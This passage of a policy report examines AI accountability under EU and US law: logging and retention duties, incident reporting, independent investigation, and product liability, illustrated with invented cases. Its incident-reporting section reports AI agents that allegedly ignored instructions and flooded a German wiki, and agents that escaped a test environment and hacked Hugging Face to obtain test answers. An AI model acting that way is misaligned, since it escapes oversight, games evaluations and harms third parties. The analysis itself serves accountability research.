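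- Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces it.
- Article 26 gives the deployer the same minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The Act is vague about what a log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance by physical features such as their faces. Those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. The Act has no such list for benefits systems, so it doesn't explicitly require them to record the model version or the text the caseworker saw.

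The retention duties also cover only logs that the supplier or agency controls. If the detailed log of Maria's summary is on the model provider's servers, the supplier and the agency may have no duty to keep it, and Articles 19 and 26 do not bind a company that only provides the model. A different article partly closes this gap by requiring the supplier and the model provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs to comply. An amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty's usefulness will depend on whether suppliers remember to ask for logs.

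Six months is too short for failures like those in Michigan. The first lawsuit over MiDAS began 18 months after the system went live. By then, an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted those from the first year of accusations. The Act also requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose, which for benefits should arguably mean keeping logs until people can no longer appeal or sue, but busy agencies are likely to remember the six-month figure.

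The logging duties would probably not have covered several of the worst public failures. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Robodebt's arithmetic and the if-then rules in MiDAS probably do not meet this definition, although the Dutch risk model would. Maria's supplier might try to claim an exemption for software that only prepares material for a human assessment, but the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

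None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Start of the logging duties |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed sensitive use, such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

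The long transition for existing systems gives agencies and suppliers a reason to launch early. A benefits system that went into service on 1 December 2027 could run for two years and eight months before the duties applied, as long as nobody changed its design significantly.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Authorities will presume that a company following the European standard complies. The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes an earlier draft as a common set of logging requirements for use with risk management.

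The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. That would leave suppliers about six months before the first deadline. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs. It also sets requirements for deciding which events to record and for continually reassessing that choice. This flexibility makes sense for a standard covering every sector, but it probably leaves a lot to the supplier's judgement. A supplier that never considered family loans may not record the entries that would reveal the mistake.

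### Records made before anything goes wrong

Logs begin when a system starts running. Three other kinds of record exist before then and can show who was supposed to be in charge or what an agency expected to happen.

Public algorithm registers list the automated tools that agencies use. The Netherlands opened a national register in 2022, the United Kingdom has a reporting standard that became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, and American federal agencies publish yearly inventories. Official reviews found all three far from complete:

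- The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, of which about 5 per cent were in the register.
- A British parliamentary committee found only 33 published records by January 2025.
- The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had left out information or got it wrong.

The registers have grown since these reviews, but some gaps are built in. The American inventories do not list the military's individual uses, and a state system like MiDAS would not appear in a federal inventory. An agency also can't register a chatbot it doesn't know its staff are using.

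A complete register would mostly help people find out which parties were involved. Maria could learn that the benefits office uses summarising software and perhaps who supplied it, but not what the software did with her file. Article 26 of the AI Act will add some pressure by forbidding public authorities to use a high-risk system if they find it missing from the EU's database, and by requiring deployers to inform people when such a system helps make a decision about them.

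The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is more useful for judging fault. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* lists the deployers, including public bodies and private companies that provide public services, that must complete one before using most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe who the system will affect, what could go wrong, how people will supervise it and how complaints will be handled. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* adds that the deployer must update the assessment when circumstances change and send the results to the supervising authority.

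On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, with comments open until 15 January 2027. It was also looking for deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duty to carry out these assessments starts. Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once it is final.

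In Maria's case, the agency might write that caseworkers check every figure against the bank statement. An investigator could compare this with the eight-minute limit and ask the manager who signed the assessment how both could be true. The main danger is that agencies will fill in the form without thinking. In similar cases they may reuse an older assessment or the supplier's. As the checklist in Robodebt showed, a false answer on a form protects no one, but it gives investigators a dated statement to ask about.

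Inside a model provider, an early record of responsibilities could also help. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but providers that sign its safety chapter must divide up responsibility for severe, large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four responsibilities. In outline, they work like this:

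- Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages risk.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks of particular models.
- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and watching how they do it.
- Assurance means checking that the arrangements work.

Providers have to describe this allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles Thompson's proposal to appoint overseers in advance, and it would make it harder for a provider to claim after a disaster that the problem was nobody's job. But it would do little for Maria, because a model that confuses loans with income does not pose the kind of risk the Code covers. Public agencies could copy the idea by naming one person who is responsible for each automated system and one who checks it.

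### Whether keeping more logs harms privacy

Logs of public decisions contain some of the most sensitive information people give to the state. Hackers can steal every extra copy, and officials can misuse it. Removing names helps only partly, because people can sometimes still be identified. The Dutch tax office's fraud blacklist, itself a collection of records, shows that the danger is real.

An employee at the same office deleted monthly overviews on privacy grounds, and those overviews were evidence in a discrimination investigation. The AI Act does not fully resolve this conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence, because its six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

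The privacy objection is much weaker for some records than for others. Five of the eleven records in the table need not contain anything about Maria: the model version, the change records, the filter settings, the system prompt and the test results. Organisations could keep these for decades at little risk to her. One of the most revealing entries in the MiDAS logs was the single word "batch", which contains no personal information. Storing the summary of Maria's bank statement adds some risk, but not much if the agency has to keep the statement anyway. The objection is stronger if the supplier and the model provider keep copies too.

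A short retention period limits the damage from a leak. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for an initial period and keeping them longer if an incident needs investigation or the agent does risky work. In benefits cases, an appeal or complaint should automatically stop the logs from being deleted.

Sealed storage would allow longer retention periods. The agency could encrypt the full record and give the key to an outside body, such as an ombudsman. The supplier would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The supplier couldn't read Maria's bank statement from the hash, and the agency couldn't alter its record without the change being detectable. The agency could still destroy the file, but the hash would show that it had existed.

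Under access by order, investigators see the logs only when they have a specific reason. Under the July 2026 law, the EU's AI Office can order companies and agencies to preserve data and give access to systems that it supervises directly, and courts can sometimes order disclosure in a lawsuit. This protects privacy well, but an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

None of these answers fully helps people who do not know they have grounds for complaint, like the many in Michigan who never saw the questionnaire. To help them, an agency could keep the records of a random 1 per cent of decisions for several years. With an error rate like Michigan's, that sample would be more than enough to expose a bad rule, though it could not prove the case of anyone outside it.

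## Incident reporting and independent investigation

Stored logs are useful only once somebody with the power to demand them knows that something has gone wrong. If Maria's benefits office receives several complaints about family loans, the authority that oversees such software may never hear of them. Incident reporting laws require companies or agencies to report such problems so that someone can investigate. Most of these laws are new. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made such reports mandatory for general-purpose AI. Several American states have since followed.

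### What counts as a serious incident

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

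Near misses do not count as serious incidents, but an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives examples from the Commission's draft, such as a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment. Maria's refusal could therefore count even though a caseworker made the final decision.

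It is less clear that the refusal breached the kind of law the Act covers, because the Act refers to obligations under EU law and rules on housing benefit are mostly national. Maria's lawyer could argue that the false income figure broke the EU's data protection rules, which require personal data to be accurate. If the software made the mistake more often for applicants of one ethnic origin, discrimination law would give her a stronger argument. A supplier could plausibly decide that it did not have to report a single misread bank statement.

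American state laws set a much higher bar. California's SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful general-purpose models. It lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to the model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of the model that causes death or injury
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

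Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A benefits scandal would almost certainly fall outside this definition, even if it ruined many families.

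### Who has to report, and how quickly

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Supplier of a high-risk system | Serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No |
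| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Provider of one of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier model developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | Only anonymised yearly summaries |
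| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier model developer | Same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the office's yearly reports |
| Japan, procurement guideline | Public bodies and their contractors | AI incident in government use | No fixed period | Another government body | It stays within government |
| Brazil, judicial resolution | Courts | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Another public body | It stays within the state |

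Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the reporting period starts when the supplier or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The supplier may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Maria's supplier would want to rewrite its faulty instruction at once, and this rule gives the authority a chance to preserve the old one. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and, if the case concerns fundamental rights, tell the public bodies that protect them.

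The two-day deadline would rarely help people who depend on public benefits. A "widespread infringement" has to affect people in several EU countries, so a failure like the Dutch one would normally fall under the 15-day limit.

Deployers have a separate duty under Article 26. A benefits office that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the supplier, then any importer or distributor and the national authority. If it cannot reach the supplier, it must make the report itself. Police forces may leave out sensitive operational data. The duty is valuable because it gives the authority a second source, and because the agency using the system will often learn of the harm long before the supplier does.

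Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the largest ones. The Act's scope provision covers them wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The deadlines in days come from the voluntary Code of Practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they are the same as in Article 73, with an additional limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the provider's response. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps the documents for at least five years, whereas the Act's minimum for a benefits system's logs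 is six months.

Public bodies seldom have to report AI incidents themselves. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such duties in 19 countries and the EU, excluding the United States and China. They found only two duties already operating, in Japan and Brazil, that require public bodies to report AI incidents to another part of the state. Both create a record, but neither gives anyone outside the state a way to hold the state accountable.

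### Which duties apply today

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the regime but left Article 73's start date at 2 August 2026. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on the same delayed dates as the logging duties: December 2027 for new benefits systems and as late as August 2030 for existing ones. The deployer's duty to report is delayed in the same way. Article 73 therefore probably requires almost no one to report anything for now.

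The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published the draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025). The Commission seems not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the loan example could still change.

The duties on model providers took effect sooner. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Model providers, which are furthest from any particular public decision, therefore already have to report, while the agencies and their suppliers mostly do not.

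### Whether Article 73 would have caught the earlier failures

Suppose Article 73 had been fully in force wherever the earlier failures happened.

| Failure | Is it an AI system? | Is the use high-risk? | Is the harm listed? | Who would have had to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Probably not | Yes, benefits | Probably | Nobody |
| Dutch risk model | Yes | Probably, benefits | Yes, discrimination | The tax office, about itself |
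| MiDAS | Probably not | Yes, benefits | Probably | Nobody |
| West Midlands Police | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful | Nobody |
| Minab | Yes | Military use is excluded | Yes, deaths | Nobody |
| Deloitte's review | Yes | No | No | Nobody |

The simple rules in Robodebt and MiDAS probably do not count as AI under the Act, so the incident reporting duty, like the logging duties, would not apply to them. Some rule-based systems do count. The Act's 2026 amendments include "symbolic AI and expert systems" in a list of technologies that inspection bodies may be authorised to assess. An expert system combines many rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance, which neither Robodebt nor MiDAS did. This distinction is irrelevant to someone wrongly accused of fraud. A duty that applied to all automated decisions about benefits would have covered both systems.

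If MiDAS had counted as AI, the duty to report would probably have fallen on Michigan's agency, not on FAST, the contractor. The Act's definition of a provider includes a public body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The agency would then have had to report that its own rule, which treated silence as fraud, was unlawful.

The Dutch tax office would have been in the same position. It regarded the nationality indicator as a useful predictor, so it might never have "become aware" of a serious incident. The data protection regulator's findings in 2020 would have made the problem hard to deny, but by then an outsider had already discovered it. Self-reporting works much better for unexpected malfunctions than for policies the organisation believes in.

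The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, but no entry covers looking up an old football match. However, a deployer can become the provider if it changes an ordinary tool's purpose to a high-risk one. If West Midlands Police had asked Copilot to profile individual fans, the force itself might have had to report.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the Minab strike. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so it is less clear whether it would exempt a model provider from its duty under Article 55. Even if it applied, that duty would have achieved little here, because Anthropic has said it does not know exactly how the military used Claude.

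### What reaches the public without a duty

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from journalists and volunteers. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories about the same event. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Countries that use it could compare their reports, but it doesn't require anyone to file one.

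*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much companies themselves disclose. The study collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US securities regulator, which requires companies to warn investors about important risks. Two language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the study could compare filings from before and after the event.

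In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

These figures cover only public records, so they would miss a confidential report to a regulator. Securities filings are also meant to protect investors, which a public agency doesn't have. A wrongful benefit refusal would appear in a filing only if a listed company had supplied the software and expected the mistake to cost it money.

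Laws outside the United States and China do not fill this gap. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions in their sample that require or recommend incident reports. Only three set both a deadline and a penalty for not reporting, and 19 state no consequence. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions they studied have no reporting duty of their own.

### What OpenAI told the European Commission

Even a binding duty leaves companies a lot of discretion. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took over a German website (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The agents reportedly left about 18,000 messages on the site, DSEwiki, which programmers can edit much as they would Wikipedia (*EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The episode then stayed secret for weeks, according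 to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Euronews, 2026). In early September, OpenAI confirmed it and promised a framework for future disclosures (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026).

On 7 September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Commission did not say when it had received the report or which provision the report fell under. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event does not clearly meet the legal definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with messages is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. He suggests that filing was easier because the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

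OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but outsiders cannot check them because neither the report nor the reasoning is public.

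Lawyers also disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report the more serious Hugging Face case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to their test. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report but may not require one for future incidents. Arnold and Llerena think the American state laws arguably did not require one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt about whether the Act even covers models that escape during testing.

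*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The request suggests that formal reports had not given the Commission a full count.

### How to design a reporting duty

Most current rules require one organisation to report on what it controls. Having only the supplier report helps because the authority knows whom to ask and the supplier understands the software. But the supplier may not know that anyone was harmed. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. The supplier also chooses how to describe its own mistakes.

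With linked reports, each layer would describe its own part in the incident under a shared case number. Suppose Maria's benefits office reports that wrongful refusals over family loans began on 2 March. The model provider reports that it released a new version on 1 March, and the supplier reports that it rewrote its instructions on 10 March. Together, the dates suggest that the new model version caused the refusals, which no single report would have shown. The authority could also combine reports from different customers. If 20 agencies use the same software and each has three such refusals, the authority would see all 60, while an agency might dismiss its own three as bad luck.

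Linked reports would take more work, and each party's lawyers would try to blame another party. The authority would also need enough technical staff to compare the accounts. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the 20 jurisdictions whose job is to put together a full account of an incident across companies.

Near-miss reports would give earlier warning. Suppose the software miscounts loans in 10 of the 5,000 summaries it writes each day, and caseworkers catch nine of the errors. If staff report only harm, the authority has to wait for the applicant whose error was missed to notice it and complain, which might take weeks. Reporting the nine corrections would reveal the fault on the first day. But reporting each correction separately would produce 2,250 reports in a year of 250 working days, so it would make more sense for the office to report monthly totals and a few examples.

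None of the jurisdictions in the review has a binding duty to report near misses. Voluntary guidance for South Korea's financial sector comes fairly close, since it says companies should report when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system may occur. Under the EU's Code of Practice, model providers should consider near misses when they reassess risks, but they largely decide what to tell the AI Office.

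Confidential reporting is meant to overcome fear of punishment or bad publicity. India's guidelines propose a national database for reporting incidents without the threat of a penalty. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine and anonymise some of their reports, and could send a short notice first if a full report would delay fixing the problem. They would pair this with investigative powers, because existing American laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. But anonymity makes blame much harder to trace. Other agencies can learn about the problem with family loans from a report that leaves out the supplier's name, but Maria can't use it to find out who misread her bank statement.

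### What aviation keeps separate

In aviation, confidentiality is part of a system that separates finding causes from assigning blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, states that the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents. Police, courts and employers can still pursue blame, but only in separate proceedings.

Investigators publish their final report, including its conclusions about causes. They mainly protect records of what people said, such as witness statements and cockpit voice recordings, and their own working opinions. A court or other authority can release this material only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. Police can still investigate the underlying facts themselves by collecting maintenance records or questioning the airline's managers.

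The United States also has a confidential system for reporting smaller mistakes. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify.

Maria's caseworker shows why protected interviews could be useful for public decisions. The caseworker knows that eight minutes is too short to check a summary and that colleagues have stopped trying, but no log records this. The caseworker could be fired for admitting it and risks nothing by staying silent. A protected interview would probably reveal the problem with the time limit much sooner, and the managers who set the limit could no longer blame the caseworker.

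### Two partial versions for AI

The inquiries into West Midlands Police divided the work in a similar way. Cooke's inspectors examined how false claims had entered the report on Maccabi's fans, and the IOPC is examining whether individuals should face discipline. This let the inspectors publish an account of the force's failings without first proving misconduct. They could show, for example, that some material had bypassed the intelligence unit, which matters for prevention whether or not anyone broke a rule.

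But the two inquiries were not separate as aviation's are. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable after receiving the inspectors' findings, so what officers told the inspectors could affect careers. An interviewee revealed the Copilot search anyway. The case supports giving the two tasks to different bodies, but it does not show whether legal protection for witnesses would have helped.

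METR, an evaluation group, conducts something like safety investigations inside AI companies. It published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such access can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that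 Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR could tell readers this without publishing the confidential examples, much as investigators can publish the cause of an air accident without releasing the cockpit recording.

METR's weakness is that it needs the company's agreement. An air accident investigator can enter the site and seize evidence even if the airline objects, whereas a company can refuse METR access or end the arrangement. Schwab and colleagues report that evaluators describe their access as inconsistent, with days to work instead of weeks. METR also examines only the model provider's layer, so in a case like Maria's, it could learn a lot about the model without learning anything about the eight-minute limit.

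### Whether protection shields the guilty

The main objection to protected reports is that people at fault would use them to avoid accountability. An official who knew a scheme was unlawful could give a frank interview to safety investigators, and nobody could then use the interview in a disciplinary case. Victims might feel that the state had given up on justice to get the truth. Robodebt strengthens this objection, since Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson made admissions under compulsion that prosecutors cannot use.

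The usual reply is that protection should cover the statement, not the person. A prosecutor can still use emails, drafts or other witnesses that prove the same fact. Without the protection, there might have been no admission, and the public would know less about how the legal warning disappeared. Deliberate deception and destruction of evidence can also be excluded, as crimes are in the American system for pilots. This is a good reply, but it depends on other evidence surviving and on a second body being willing to look for it.

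Aviation's approach also depends on pilots sharing the danger with their passengers, which gives them a strong reason to want the cause found. Many public agencies do not meet this condition. The managers behind a bad benefits system, for example, suffer none of its effects and may have gained from the savings. Protection therefore makes much more sense for junior staff, such as Maria's caseworker or the police employee who ran the Copilot search, than for an agency's leadership or a supplier's executives, who have more to hide and more power to decide which records investigators see.

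## Liability of the companies in the supply chain

Even when an investigation establishes why a harm happened, the victim's compensation depends on liability law, which is about to change across Europe for the companies behind AI systems. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it explicitly covers software. It should make claims for physical injuries much easier, but it does almost nothing for people charged with a false benefit debt, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

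### Where and when the directive applies

The directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. But if an old system changes substantially, either through a manufacturer's update or because it keeps learning, the changed version counts as a new product. Benefits software from 2024 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

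Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's parliament was still waiting for a government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

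If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that plainly excludes software.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The following invented case involves an injury that the directive covers. Elias, who has diabetes, comes home from hospital and receives visits from municipal nurses. Their software summarises his hospital letters. One letter gives his insulin dose as 14 units, but the scanning component garbles the number. The general-purpose model that writes the summary fills in 40 instead of marking the dose as illegible. The software's supplier never tested it on bad scans. A nurse injects 40 units, and the overdose costs Elias €90,000 in treatment and lost wages.

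Elias's claim must first concern a product. Software counts as one whether it runs on the nurse's tablet or on the supplier's servers. Information does not, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The companies might therefore argue that a wrong sentence harmed Elias, and that a sentence is information. A similar argument succeeded under the old directive in 2021. A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the EU's highest court held that this did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is much weaker for software whose whole purpose is to summarise medical records correctly. It might work better for a general chatbot that someone asks for advice.

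The supplier is a manufacturer because it developed the software. A company is also a manufacturer if it has someone else design a product for it or puts its own name on a product. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its EU importer and authorised representative are also liable. Nursing is a service, so the directive does not cover the nurse's own mistake.

### Whether a general-purpose model is a component

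The directive never mentions general-purpose models. The preamble lists providers of AI systems among the manufacturers, but a model by itself is not necessarily a system. The definition of a component is a more promising basis for holding the model provider liable. It includes any intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it, which seems to cover a model that the supplier's software calls over a network. The model provider would then be liable alongside the supplier if a defect in the model made the whole product defective.

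Proving that the model was defective could be hard. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the provider would argue that nobody can expect a general-purpose model to be right every time. The provider could not rely only on a warning in the manual, because the preamble states that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. Elias could not prove a defect just by showing that the provider's next model reads bad scans better. A court would probably have to decide whether a model that invents a dose is less safe than people are entitled to expect from one the provider sells for this kind of work.

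The provider also has a defence available only to component makers, who are not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. This defence would be strong if the supplier's prompt required the model always to give a number. The supplier can't escape liability by blaming the model, because it is liable for defective components that it chose to build in. Elias can therefore be much more confident of winning against the supplier than against the provider.

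This also limits FAST's defence in Michigan that, as the contractor, it had built what the agency ordered. A company that makes the whole product can escape liability if the law itself required the defect, but an agency's specification is not a law.

### How a victim can get the evidence

Elias has to prove the defect, his losses and the causal link between them, but he does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the defendant to sort and explain the material, so the supplier couldn't just send him a mass of unexplained logs. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

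If proof is still difficult, the court may have to presume part of the case. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

| What Elias shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The supplier refuses to hand over its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | The software can't keep logs that the law requires |
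| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | The summary gives a dose that appears in none of the letters |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of such a defect | The causal link | Too much insulin typically causes this kind of injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link or both | Elias can't explain the inner workings of the model |

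These rules make the AI Act's logging duties more valuable, because victims can win more easily against a supplier that ignores those duties. But the directive requires disclosure only from the defendant, and leaves evidence held by others to national law. If Elias sues only the supplier and the model provider has the logs, he may not get them, so he should probably sue both.

The other gap is that a company must disclose only the evidence it still has. Elias has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, but the AI Act lets companies delete many logs after six months. A supplier that lawfully deleted its logs has probably not failed to disclose them, so Elias would have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

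Under the directive, even if the nurse should have noticed that 40 units was far too much, that mistake does not reduce what the companies owe Elias, and only his own negligence could. A clause telling staff to verify every figure would therefore not help the supplier much against a victim's claim, although it may matter when the supplier and its customer divide the loss between them.

### Who pays when one company is insolvent

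Suppose a court finds all three companies liable. Under national law, it sets the model provider's share of the €90,000 at 20 per cent, the supplier's at 50 per cent and the scanning company's at 30 per cent. The supplier is insolvent and pays nothing.

If each company owed only its own share, Elias would get €18,000 from the provider and €27,000 from the scanning company. He would recover €45,000 and bear the other €45,000 himself.

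The directive requires joint and several liability instead, so Elias can claim the whole €90,000 from any company that is liable. If he claims it from the model provider, the provider has a right of recourse, meaning it can recover part of the money from the others. It can certainly claim €27,000 from the scanning company. The directive leaves the question of who bears the insolvent supplier's €45,000 to national law. The provider could bear all of it, or the solvent companies could split it in proportion to their shares, as German and French law generally provide.

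| Who bears the loss | Each pays only its share | Joint and several, payer bears the gap | Joint and several, solvent companies split the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (20%) | €18,000 | €63,000 | €36,000 |
| Supplier (50%, insolvent) | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Scanning company (30%) | €27,000 | €27,000 | €54,000 |
| Elias | €45,000 | €0 | €0 |

Splitting the gap costs the provider another €45,000 × 20/50 = €18,000 and the scanning company €45,000 × 30/50 = €27,000.

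Companies object that joint and several liability makes a business pay for someone else's failure. A provider with thousands of customers can hardly check each one's finances, so it could end up insuring every start-up that builds on its model. But Elias had even less chance to protect himself, since he didn't choose the supplier and probably didn't know it existed. The provider can at least require its customers to carry insurance.

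The protection also depends on more than one company being liable. The model provider owes nothing if it proves that the supplier's instructions caused the defect, and Elias must then get the full amount from the scanning company. If the scanning company also has a defence, he can claim only against the supplier, which is insolvent.

### Contracts that push liability downstream

Model providers' standard terms often include no promise of accuracy and cap the provider's liability at roughly what the customer paid over some period. They may also include an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to cover the provider's costs if someone else sues. These terms don't affect Elias, because the directive bars companies from limiting their liability to victims by contract, but they can still change who ultimately bears the loss.

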